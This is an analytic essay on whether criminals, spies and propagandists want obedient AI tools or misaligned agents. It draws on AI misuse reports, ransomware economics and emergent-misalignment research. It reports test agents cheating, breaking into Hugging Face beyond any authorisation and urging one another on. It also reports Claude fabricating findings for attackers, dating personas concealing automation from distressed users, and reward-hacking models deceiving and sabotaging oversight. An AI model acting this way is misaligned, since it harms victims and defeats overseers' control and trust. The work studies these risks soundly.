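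The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra break-ins did not improve their scores. A misuser whose agent behaved like this would be more likely to get caught and would gain nothing.

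Supervision did not prevent the attack. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the message-board activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected software, which happened to wipe the board, and within days the agents had made another. The company connected its own models to the attack only after a security alert on 19 July. An extortionist working alone would be much less likely to notice such activity.

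Most of this was overstepping in pursuit of an assigned goal, and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes it the same way. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. One paused because nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, and another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. No human had assigned these aims, even if they grew out of a task that humans did assign. An agent can therefore start as a tool and go some way towards becoming a villain.

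In the invented example, suppose that an overstep loses the extortionist 80, the same as a betrayal by the villain. If q is the chance of an overstep, the autonomous tool is then worth 58 − 80q. At a q of 10%, this falls to 50, which is no better than checking every message. But q would have to reach 42.5% before the tool was worth as little as the villain. The risk of overstepping is therefore a reason for the extortionist to supervise an obedient agent rather than replace it with a disobedient one.

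A vandal who wants surprises can get some from an agent that is trying to obey, because it may sometimes overstep. If stray damage is worth 40 to the vandal, an obedient agent that oversteps just 5% of the time is worth 58 + 0.05 × 40 = 60, which eliminates the villain's remaining lead.

Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, expects attackers to deliberately deploy groups of agents that act like those in the Hugging Face incident. Attackers would presumably want the agents' persistence and teamwork, and tolerate their overstepping. However, the incident is weak evidence of what such agents would do for a criminal, because it happened in a test that had reduced safeguards and rewarded break-ins.

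### What happens when the orders change?

An obedient agent can also resemble a villain simply because its orders are villainous. Suppose the extortionist tells an autonomous agent to keep disrupting a company's business by any means it can find, then leaves it alone for a year. An observer would see the agent attack the company day after day with nobody directing it, and a villain that hated the company might behave the same way.

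The difference appears when the operator's goals change. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish two forms of alignment, by which they roughly mean that a system tries to do what its designers or users want. A statically aligned system has goals that match its operator's current goals but may not match later ones, while a dynamically aligned system's goals change with its operator's. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, but the distinction applies just as well to an agent that harasses a company.

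An extortionist needs the dynamic kind. A company pays a ransom because it expects the attack to stop, so an extortionist who can't call off the agent has little to offer in return. Anyone whose plan has several stages needs it too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can't carry out deliberate multi-step plans with a system they don't reliably control, although they add that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act.

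Being able to change a machine's orders is no use to an operator who cannot send new ones because they are in prison, cut off from the machine or dead. An obedient agent with a standing order and a villain with the same goal would then be equally useful at first. The villain might last longer, because an obedient agent could stop if somebody else, such as the police, took over its controls. But an obedient agent would last about as long if nobody could revoke its order, so even here the operator benefits because the machine can't be recalled, not because it chose its own goal. This situation matters most for people who do not expect to survive their own attack.

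### Does easier alignment help malevolent designers?

If most misusers are better off with obedient systems, research that makes AI more obedient may help them too. Yum makes this argument about language agents in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024). Language agents combine a language model with text files that record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary language. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had proposed them as a safer kind of AI because people could give them goals in plain words and read their reasoning.

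Yum accepts that language agents would be easier to align with human intentions. But some human intentions are harmful, so it would also become easier to build systems that pursue those. Governments, criminals and terrorists have strong incentives to try, and Yum thinks that just believing alignment has become easy could encourage them. Yum concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

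Yum considers the objection that misaligned AI is already so dangerous that malicious alignment adds little. He replies that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, like a program that was supposed to write Christmas carols and produced nonsense, but a system aligned with a destructive goal would almost always be dangerous. He also considers the objection that malicious people can already get AI to do harm, and answers that easier alignment would mainly help those who lack the programming skill to build their own system.

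He also imagines a powerful organisation that wants to use AI to build a biological weapon but hesitates because the system might make an unforeseen error. If its members could read the system's plans, they might go ahead. In the payoff formula, this organisation is deterred by q, which easier alignment could lower. In the invented example, an extortionist who could get only villains would supervise one closely, for a payoff of at most 40. Obedient agents would raise that to 58. A vandal who had to switch from a villain to an obedient agent would go from 60 to 58. Better alignment therefore helps a misuser with a definite purpose much more than it hurts one who enjoys chaos.

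The best reply comes from Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers whose proposal Yum criticises. *Is Alignment Unsafe?* argues that the right comparison is between a world with better alignment and a world where AI advances without it. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as mass surveillance, depend on general progress in AI and would probably arrive in both worlds. The list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which alignment is meant to prevent. Yum would have to show that alignment adds more expected harm through misuse than it removes by keeping AI under control. Examples of bungled carols don't help show this, because people who fear misalignment worry about highly capable systems that pursue the wrong goal competently.

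This is a strong reply to Yum's claim that language agents would do more harm than good, because that claim requires a comparison he never makes. It is a much weaker reply to his claim that easier alignment helps malicious people. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns and accepts that there may be difficult trade-offs between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse.

The size of the trade-off depends on what developers align a system with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that current training usually aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a misuser, while harmlessness makes it less useful, but a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness. The two also describe aligning a system with everyone whose interests matter morally, not just whoever runs it, which would not increase misuse even in principle.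 Such a system would refuse to help the extortionist because it would also consider the interests of the company and its customers. It would protect them only as long as the extortionist could not retrain it.

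## What do criminals and state hackers ask AI to do?

The payoff formula predicts that people who steal for money or spy for a government will want a machine that needs little supervision and has no aims of its own. Records of how such people have used AI can partly test this prediction, but what people choose shows what they prefer only if they had an alternative. A hacker who uses an obedient model might have preferred a misaligned one if it had been available.

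Most of the records come from AI companies, which describe some of the users they ban, and from security firms, which investigate break-ins and test the tools that criminals sell to one another.

### What did 832 banned accounts want?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, so the sample is not random. The researchers collected 13,873 observations of malicious activity from these accounts.

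Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help developing capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware, and 84.4% sought help evading defences, for example by disguising malicious files. Most of these attackers evidently did not want to be noticed. An attacker who depends on staying hidden has a high L in the payoff formula, because a system that draws attention to itself can end the operation.

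Only 2.8% of the observations fell under ATT&CK's impact category, which covers destroying data and disrupting systems. This is weak evidence that attackers rarely want destruction, because copying stolen data out of a victim's network also made up 2.8%, and theft is the goal of many attacks. Both happen late in an attack, and most of these attackers used Claude to prepare. The impact category also includes locking files for ransom, so some of its 2.8% may have been about money.

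The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score doesn't measure success or intent, since a novice who produces dangerous software by accident can score highly.

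Attackers also changed the kind of work they handed over. Requests to develop capabilities fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%, while requests to search for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and requests to automate the copying of data by 6.2%. An attacker can inspect malware before using it but can't check an agent's moves inside a live network in advance, so attackers were starting to trust the model with more. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although those accounts scored no higher than the ones that used only the chat window.

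These totals can't show whether anyone asked for a misaligned character. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack or decides its own next step, which Guru and colleagues consider a serious gap. It also has no entry for a model with its own aims, so a request for one would have been counted under other categories. Accounts of individual operations are more informative.

### Who chose the targets?

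Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents them as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

One is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drones. AI agents set up its phishing campaigns, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The group's members stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions, but a person still chose each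 target.

Spies have good reason to make that decision themselves. A government that wants the design of a particular drone gains little if the agent chooses to read somebody else's email instead. The government may also lose its access if the agent does something conspicuous. When GTG-20006 copied conversations from victims' WhatsApp accounts, for example, it suppressed the read receipts so that the owners would not notice.

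Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They were much less selective. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That attacker also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

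These operators often gave the agents only a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and did not understand the systems they were stealing from. This comes close to letting the agents choose the victims, but the operators had already decided what they wanted from them. They posted one company's stolen data on a public website to pressure it into paying a ransom. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had extorted, through programs that pay for reports of security flaws.

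Extortionists targeting an energy company claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports only the claim, not that they used this power, as someone who wanted chaos might have. If a misaligned character had switched off the chargers on its own initiative, the extortionists would have lost their threat before anyone had paid.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a faster operation that Google investigated. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud computers and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. Investigators suspect the attacker wanted money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The attacker gave the AI agents a simple prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents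 then managed the scanning, fixed problems and switched network addresses without further help. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

| Operation | What people decided | What ran unattended |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 (espionage) | Each target; changes to the agents' instructions | Rewriting detected malware; renewing stolen access; copying files from cloud storage |
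| ShinyHunters affiliates (extortion) | General goals; how to make money from the data | Exploring victims' systems; writing and running programs; most of the data theft |
| Six-hour campaign (credential theft) | The prompt and the playbooks | Scanning; fixing problems; switching network addresses |

In all three cases, people had the AI work autonomously toward goals they set themselves. Anthropic similarly found that people in the operations it disrupted kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money from them. It also treats how autonomously the AI works and how much harm an operation does as separate matters. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

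In the invented example, the extortionist had to check everything or nothing. Real attackers check a few decisions and leave the rest to the machine, which removes most of c while keeping q low. Anthropic's economic explanation, which doesn't require the machine to want anything, is that autonomy cuts the cost of an attack and leaves the possible reward largely unchanged, so attackers can target victims who were not worth attacking before.

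In the most hands-off operation in Anthropic's report, a Chinese-speaking espionage group ran thirteen agents on a schedule, with nobody supervising them, to gather public military and government material. The agents still collected what the group had told them to and delivered summaries to it.

A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously stolen data from hotel booking companies attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He said he wanted access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but he never got it. He presumably wanted a more capable model, since a criminal who wanted a misaligned character would have had little reason to look for one in an unreleased Claude.

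### What do invented findings cost a spy?

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Outside researchers disputed the claim of 90% autonomy, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

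People chose the targets. They also had to approve moving from scouting a network to attacking it, using stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of which data to take. Giving up these approvals would save an attacker very little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, two to six hours of AI work needed five to twenty minutes of human attention.

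The attackers had a harder time verifying the results, because Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to validate everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so it made these errors while doing what looked like a legitimate job, not out of malice. In the payoff formula, its fabrications lowered p and raised c even though q was close to zero.

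An operator will discover a false claim about a password the first time they try to log in. But if a misaligned character hid the most valuable document from them, they could find out only by searching the stolen files again.

The problem may have shrunk since 2025. Some attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report left their agents working for hours or days at a time, which they probably would not have done if most of the results were worthless. But people were still reviewing the agents' work.

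Unpredictability also puts off people who write malware. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, discusses malware that asks an AI model to write part of its code after it has infected a computer. The researchers imagine a criminal who has 100 infected computers each get a new attack program from a chatbot. Some of the programs would not run, others would behave differently from the rest, and the attack might only partly work. The AI company could also cut off the malware's access as soon as it noticed. For these reasons, they doubt that many criminals will adopt the technique. If criminals avoid a model because its output is inconsistent, they are even less likely to buy one that is inconsistent on purpose.

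### What do underground sellers advertise?

Criminals can buy AI services on underground forums and, increasingly, on the open web. The adverts are a useful sign of demand, because sellers promise what they think customers will pay for. Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, is advertised as having "no filters, no guardrails". Xanthorox was advertised as a private AI running on its own computers. Both sellers promise a model that will do what the customer asks, and Xanthorox's seller also promises that nobody else will see the request.

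The sellers rarely have their own model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that researchers traced Kriminal.ai to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* reports that newer versions of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that first appeared in 2023, also run on other companies' models. Subscriptions typically cost €60 to €100 a month. At the cheap end of the market, Rapid7 finds that criminals often just use free tools or stolen access to legitimate AI.

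At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no AI models that criminals had built themselves. They think this makes economic sense, because a criminal who jailbreaks a commercial model benefits from research that cost its developer billions of dollars. Uncensored open models were free but less powerful. Criminals were therefore paying for jailbroken versions of the most capable assistants, despite the jailbreak tax and the risk of being watched.

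Xanthorox does, however, come with a character. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the $300-a-month service for *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* and found that it answered as a flirtatious woman with a menacing streak. When they asked for malicious code, it wrote clear, working programs that did exactly what they had specified. Like the crooked car seller that Shanahan and colleagues imagine, Xanthorox talks like a villain but is built to do what its user asks.

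The reviewers could not see how the persona would help a criminal, and they often found it annoying. They suggest it may appeal to customers who enjoy the conversation and aren't planning a crime. As far as they could tell, the seller had customised the model only to remove its restrictions and give it this personality. The model had no information about recent software flaws, and its internet access did not work. Scammers and propagandists have clearer uses for a persona, because they need to pose as somebody else.

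Even Xanthorox's seller would close the accounts of customers who used it to build phishing sites. The reviewers point out that anyone who secretly resells a large company's model has to watch what customers do with it, because the company may notice and shut the service down. A model that produced harmful material nobody had asked for would increase that risk, so the seller has its own reason to avoid a misaligned character.

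### Why do ransomware gangs keep their word?

Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the gang behind it sells the key. The victim has to pay before finding out whether the key works. A gang that takes the money and sends nothing may lose many later payments if other victims hear about it.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 481 ransomware attacks on organisations from 2019 to 2022, using records from the police and from a company that helps victims respond. Of the 119 victims who paid, three (2.5%) never received a decryption key. Another eight (6.7%) received one that at first worked only partly or not at all, and at least nine (7.6%) faced further demands for money. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because victims do not always report what happened afterwards. Even so, they describe an orderly system in which the gangs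 mostly honour their agreements.

Victims can use this. In a 2020 case, a manufacturer negotiated a demand of about €38,000 down to €22,000 and paid, but received only one of the three keys it needed. It argued that failing to deliver would damage the attacker's reputation, and the attacker handed over the other two without further payment.

The gangs had mixed results when they broke their promises. One attacker accepted about €10,000 and then demanded roughly €1.3 million, claiming that the first price covered only one server. The victim refused and instead spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. Another victim, which had already paid about €6,000, paid another €4,500 when asked and then got all its files back.

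Ransomware gangs try to look trustworthy. *Examining the Role of Ransomware Darknet Platforms in Building Trust* looked at the websites of ten prominent groups and found features such as published ethical policies and tools that prove the gang can unlock a file. According to WeLiveSecurity, a gang's reputation can affect what a professional negotiator advises the victim to do. Police have also taken advantage of gangs' dependence on their reputations. In February 2024, an international operation seized the servers of LockBit, then a leading gang. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* cites research by Max Smeets, which found that the operation also destroyed LockBit's reputation.

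A gang that let a misaligned character handle its victims would risk this reputation. If the character withheld a key because it enjoyed the victim's distress, the gang would lose ransoms from future victims who heard about it, so L is larger than the single ransom. Many gangs also rent their software and name to affiliates, so one affiliate's misbehaving AI could reduce everyone's income.

An obedient AI negotiator would suit a ransomware gang better, because the gang needs one that will lower the price when the gang decides to. Meurs and colleagues also studied 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups. The third version of LockBit's operation cut its demands by only 7.7% on average, and 6.7% of its victims paid. Three other large groups, Akira, Conti and REvil, offered average discounts of 22% to 41%, and about a third of their victims paid. The groups may have differed in other ways,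 so the discounts may not explain the gap in payment rates. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that an extortionist benefits from a negotiator who never lowers the price.

Reputation matters less to gangs that steal data. A victim can test a decryption key but cannot check whether a thief has deleted every copy of a file. The theoretical model in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* suggests that maximising reputation is critical when a gang only locks files, but not when it can also sell what it has stolen. The response firm Coveware reported that some gangs had broken their word after victims paid to protect stolen data, according to WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities.

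The ShinyHunters affiliates make their money from stolen data, so they have less reason than a traditional ransomware gang to keep their promises. But that doesn't give them a reason to want a misaligned character. A gang that sells a victim's files after taking a ransom chooses to do so for its own profit. If a misaligned character published the files before the victim paid, the gang would have nothing left to ransom and less to sell.

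### Who is missing from these records?

AI companies can describe only the misusers they catch, and each company sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of GTG-1002 that it cannot see what the group did with other systems. It also chooses which cases to publish, and dramatic ones are more likely to be chosen. A company that sells AI may also have its own reasons to emphasise how capable its model was.

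Outside observers have seen less autonomy. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that AI in malware mostly supported separate functions and did not run whole operations. This may be changing, since the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly deploying groups of autonomous agents. If the AI companies have exaggerated anything, it is probably how much work attackers hand over to AI. People would then control even more of the work than the companies report, which is little evidence that they want a machine with its own aims.

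Open models leave a larger gap. People run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. *Consiglieres in the Shadow (2025)* identified more than 11,000 uncensored open models, one of them with over 19 million installs. State hackers use private models too. During a campaign against American medical facilities, a group linked to China ran one on cloud computers it had broken into, ITPro reports, so no AI company would have seen its requests.

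This gap matters because the records are thinnest for open models, where misusers have the most choice. A person can train an open model to be either a tool or a villain, whereas getting a villain out of Claude or Gemini would take extra effort.

Some evidence about private use has become public, and so far most of it involves people who wanted a model that would not refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found uncensored models inside hundreds of malicious applications, which offered services such as malicious code and erotic role-play. WYSU mentions people who used altered models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. But these are anecdotes and counts of software, and people who boast online are unlikely to be representative.

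Investigators who start from the victim's side provide a partial check because they can examine a break-in no matter which model the attacker used. The investigation of the six-hour campaign, for example, traced the attack to the cloud computers where it had run. But investigators might still find a misaligned character's work hard to recognise. If an extortionist's agent wiped a company's files for its own reasons, an investigator could easily mistake the result for a botched ransomware attack or for sabotage that someone had ordered.

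The gap matters more for some misusers than for others. An extortionist who moves from Claude to a private model escapes one company's monitoring but still has to persuade victims to pay and avoid the police. A spy agency still wants particular documents. Their reasons for avoiding a villainous AI don't depend on whose model they use, so uncaught extortionists and spies probably want much the same things as those Anthropic banned. The same can't be assumed of vandals, because someone who built a villainous AI at home for amusement would appear in none of these records unless it did enough damage for somebody to investigate.

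## Why do some misusers ask for a character, and what else do they get?

Scammers and propagandists often need an AI to pose as a person, such as a woman in love, a worried voter or a commander looking for recruits. The persona has a name, a past and opinions, but it remains a compliant tool as long as the operator sets its goals. Some people ask for a villain only because playing one can make a model less likely to refuse their requests, as in some jailbreaks that OpenAI examined.

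### The false lover

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger courts or befriends a victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such scams, most of them survivors of trafficking into compounds in Southeast Asia. The companies gave their workers characters to play. One survivor had to pose as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Few men would ask much about that trade, and it suggested she didn't need their money.

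An AI can play the same part under the same orders. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said the main obstacle to this was that forced labour still cost less.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could build the relationship alone. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with one human partner and one AI, believing both were human. Both partners used scammers' methods of winning trust, though the chats stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%, a gap of only about six people. The volunteers also trusted the AI more. However, the partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had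 six hours of training, far less practice than a real scammer has. Still, an obedient model did well by being kind and attentive. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages look harmless.

Once a victim trusts the persona, workers must hand the conversation to senior staff, who extract the money. Insiders described this last stage as too important to leave to a machine. An AI persona with aims of its own could ruin the scam long before then, by demanding money in the first week or by tormenting the victim for enjoyment until he stopped replying. The scammers would then lose all the work they had put into him.

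Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used AI for most of the talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude for about 2.36 million messages, with more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had an allowance for matching and messaging, and paid to refill it. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, to do things the personas couldn't, such as live video calls.

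The studio instructed its personas never to admit to being automated and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Some users told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

Any disobedience would have hurt the studio. A persona that admitted to being an AI would have cast doubt on thousands of other personas. A cruel one might have driven customers away, or pushed a distressed user to do something that brought in the police and got the apps removed from app stores.

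### The fake citizen

Propagandists use personas to make one organisation's message look like the opinion of many independent people. Anthropic linked one such operation to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operation also made videos in which invented people, styled to look like average Iranians, promoted the group's political programme.

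People closely controlled what these characters said. A committee approved material, and shared files listed banned words and approved sources. Much of the output replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Some accounts avoided naming the group in their early posts to look neutral.

A character with its own politics could undo all this in one message by naming the group or praising a rival. The false activist could do more harm because he was talking to people inside Iran. If he goaded a contact into a reckless protest, the contact might go to prison and the group might lose a possible recruit.

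Firms that sell propaganda have even less use for a character with convictions. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that worked for whichever side paid. The agency rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences, so a character that believed in one side would have been useless for writing the other side's version.

Even a persona with a villain's name can be used for routine work. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used a persona called Deadshot, whose instructions repeated the same mission, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, across hundreds of sessions.

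A propagandist who wants outrage can ask an obedient model for posts that provoke it, and can choose whom people are outraged at. A propagandist might still hope that an unruly character would get more attention, because most of the propaganda in Anthropic's cases attracted little or no genuine engagement.

### The extremist recruiter

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned that extremists could build chatbots to win people over to their cause. There is little public evidence of this so far. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, thinks the more likely danger in the near term is that a chatbot built for other purposes keeps agreeing with a troubled user until the user's fantasies become beliefs.

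Some extremist chatbots do exist. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes how Hall tried one on Character.ai, an app where users create AI personas for others to talk to. Its creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit Hall. His test doesn't show whether the creator wanted recruits or was only playing. According to GNET (2023), far-right users of the message board 4chan got hold of LLaMA that year, a model that its developer had restricted to approved researchers, and made chatbots that promoted violence. Specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) said that recruitment bots for violent extremism already exist, counting both bots that malicious people run and ordinary models that encourage harm because they agree too readily.

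The best measurements are of Arya, a chatbot made by Gab. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots with prompts on antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes, collecting about 1,800 answers. It rated 162 of Arya's 180 answers as high-risk, compared with about one in 30 answers from mainstream systems. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes a conversation about migrants and crime in which Arya said, "Arm your household now."

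Dukić and colleagues attribute the risk more to the models' design than to what users typed, so Arya's views may suit Gab, the company that runs it. In a WIRED article carried on downes.ca, Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, answers criticism of the company's chatbots by presenting their disputed views as a selling point. This makes Arya look more like an obedient partisan than a misaligned character, although the tests can't show whether Gab wanted it to give that particular advice.

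An AI recruiter that stopped obeying would cause a violent group the same trouble as an undisciplined member. One specialist suggested that a persona could be used to pretend that a dead political leader was still alive, to fill a gap in the leadership. If that persona began giving its own orders, the real leaders could hardly overrule it without admitting that he was dead.

People planning attacks have also used AI without needing it to play a character. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. But the researchers were looking for plotters who used AI for help with operations, so their count is little evidence of how common recruiter personas are.

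### Can someone who wants a tool get a villain by accident?

A criminal who has no use for a character may still create one by training a model badly. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's experiments with wrong advice, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers, each on a single field. These copies then gave malicious or criminal answers to unrelated questions, while copies trained on correct answers did not.

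Wang and colleagues repeated the work on helpful-only models, which lack safety training and are closer to what a criminal would want to start from. A helpful-only GPT-4o trained to imitate wrong answers became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for bad advice or insecure code. This time, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers.

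Before the training, o3-mini's written reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, its reasoning sometimes included a different role, such as a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many smaller patterns, called features. Of the ten features with the most control over the misalignment, the strongest was most active on passages in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the badly trained copies reduced their misalignment.

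The wrong answers therefore seem to have brought out a villain that GPT-4o had already learned from its training text. Strengthening the feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and several of the other nine features were linked to sarcasm. A criminal who got this villain by accident might find it more ridiculous than cunning, and it would be poorly suited to writing to victims.

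### What would criminal training material do?

Wang and colleagues trained their models on bad advice and insecure code, not on criminals' own material, so the risk to a criminal is partly inferred. That risk probably depends on how the assistant behaves in the training examples.

Suppose the extortionist trains an open model on a thousand requests for ransom letters, each answered with a competent letter. The extortionist would probably get a compliant tool, because the assistant in these examples does what its user asks, as it did when users requested insecure code.

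A romance scammer who trained a model on old chat logs would run a greater risk. The model would learn to imitate someone who lies to whoever they are talking to, so it might also lie to the scammer when asked how a victim is responding. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The attitude in the training material may matter more than its subject. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two small open models on ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. Answers from an evil character made the models far more misaligned than merely wrong answers, which produced almost no misalignment even though they came from Wang and colleagues' own data. The two teams used different models and judges, so the effect of bad advice evidently varies. The evil models also kept nearly all their general knowledge, while the models trained on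 wrong answers lost some. A gang that trains a model on its members' boasts and threats may therefore be more likely to get an evil character than one that uses dry technical notes, and that character would know nearly as much as the original model.

Rewarding results could also go wrong. In a preliminary study by Wang and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main test of misalignment, yet they deceived people more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight. A gang that rewarded an agent for each theft it reported, without checking, might similarly teach it to invent thefts.

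The amount of bad material also matters. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, about three-quarters had to be wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, before the ordinary tests detected any misalignment. A criminal who relied on those tests could believe the training was safe after it had already begun to change the model.

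### Why does easy repair help both sides?

A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. In one experiment, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. A similar number of correct health answers worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. This helps developers whose models become misaligned by accident.

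A criminal can also use this remedy to remove an unwanted villain. After the repair, the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers think that examples from an unrelated field may mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour and leave more of the original habit in place. The criminal might then lose the villain and keep much of the harmful skill, so potential victims can't count on bad training to make a criminal's model harm its owner for long.

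The remedy has limits. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal levels by the end of the repair, and Wang and colleagues warn that other forms of misalignment may be harder to remove. The criminal also has to notice that something is wrong, which can be difficult because a misaligned model may describe itself as aligned. A scammer who sees only that some victims have stopped replying may blame the victims rather than the model.

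### Who pays for an unwanted villain?

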